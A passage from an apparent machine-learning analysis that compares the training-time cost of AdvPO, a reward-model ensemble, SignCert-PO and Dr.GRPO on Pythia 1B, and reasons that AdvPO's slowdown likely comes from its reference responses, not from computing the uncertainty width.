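| Dr.GRPO | 7.54 | 10.67 |

A 2,000-step Pythia 1B run took about 6.1 hours with AdvPO and 4.2 with the ensemble. These times don't include training the ensemble's extra reward models or AdvPO's pass over the training data. The ensemble's members were also small, and full-size members would need more memory and probably more time.

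Ono and colleagues attribute the slower steps to AdvPO's "modified optimization procedures" but don't break down the time, and they wrote the AdvPO code themselves. Computing the width can't account for the extra 3.4 seconds per step. Each step scored 256 responses, and the Pythia 1B embeddings have 2,048 numbers, so computing a separate width for every response would take about 2 billion operations. A modern GPU can do that in well under a millisecond. AdvPO needs even less computation because it multiplies the inverse matrix by the mean difference $g$ once and reuses the result for the whole batch.

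SignCert-PO also uses the last-layer embeddings of every response and calculates a correction from the whole batch. It ran as fast as Dr.GRPO, so collecting the embeddings is not the bottleneck.

The reference responses are a more likely cause. At one reference per prompt, AdvPO would have to score 32 more responses per step, increasing the reward model's work by one eighth. That alone seems too little to slow the entire step by 45%. Generating new references at every step would take longer than scoring them, because a language model writes responses one token at a time. If the references come from a fixed dataset, developers can avoid almost all of the added time by computing the embeddings once before training. A per-response penalty with the elliptical width needs no references, so it should run at nearly the same speed as the baseline.
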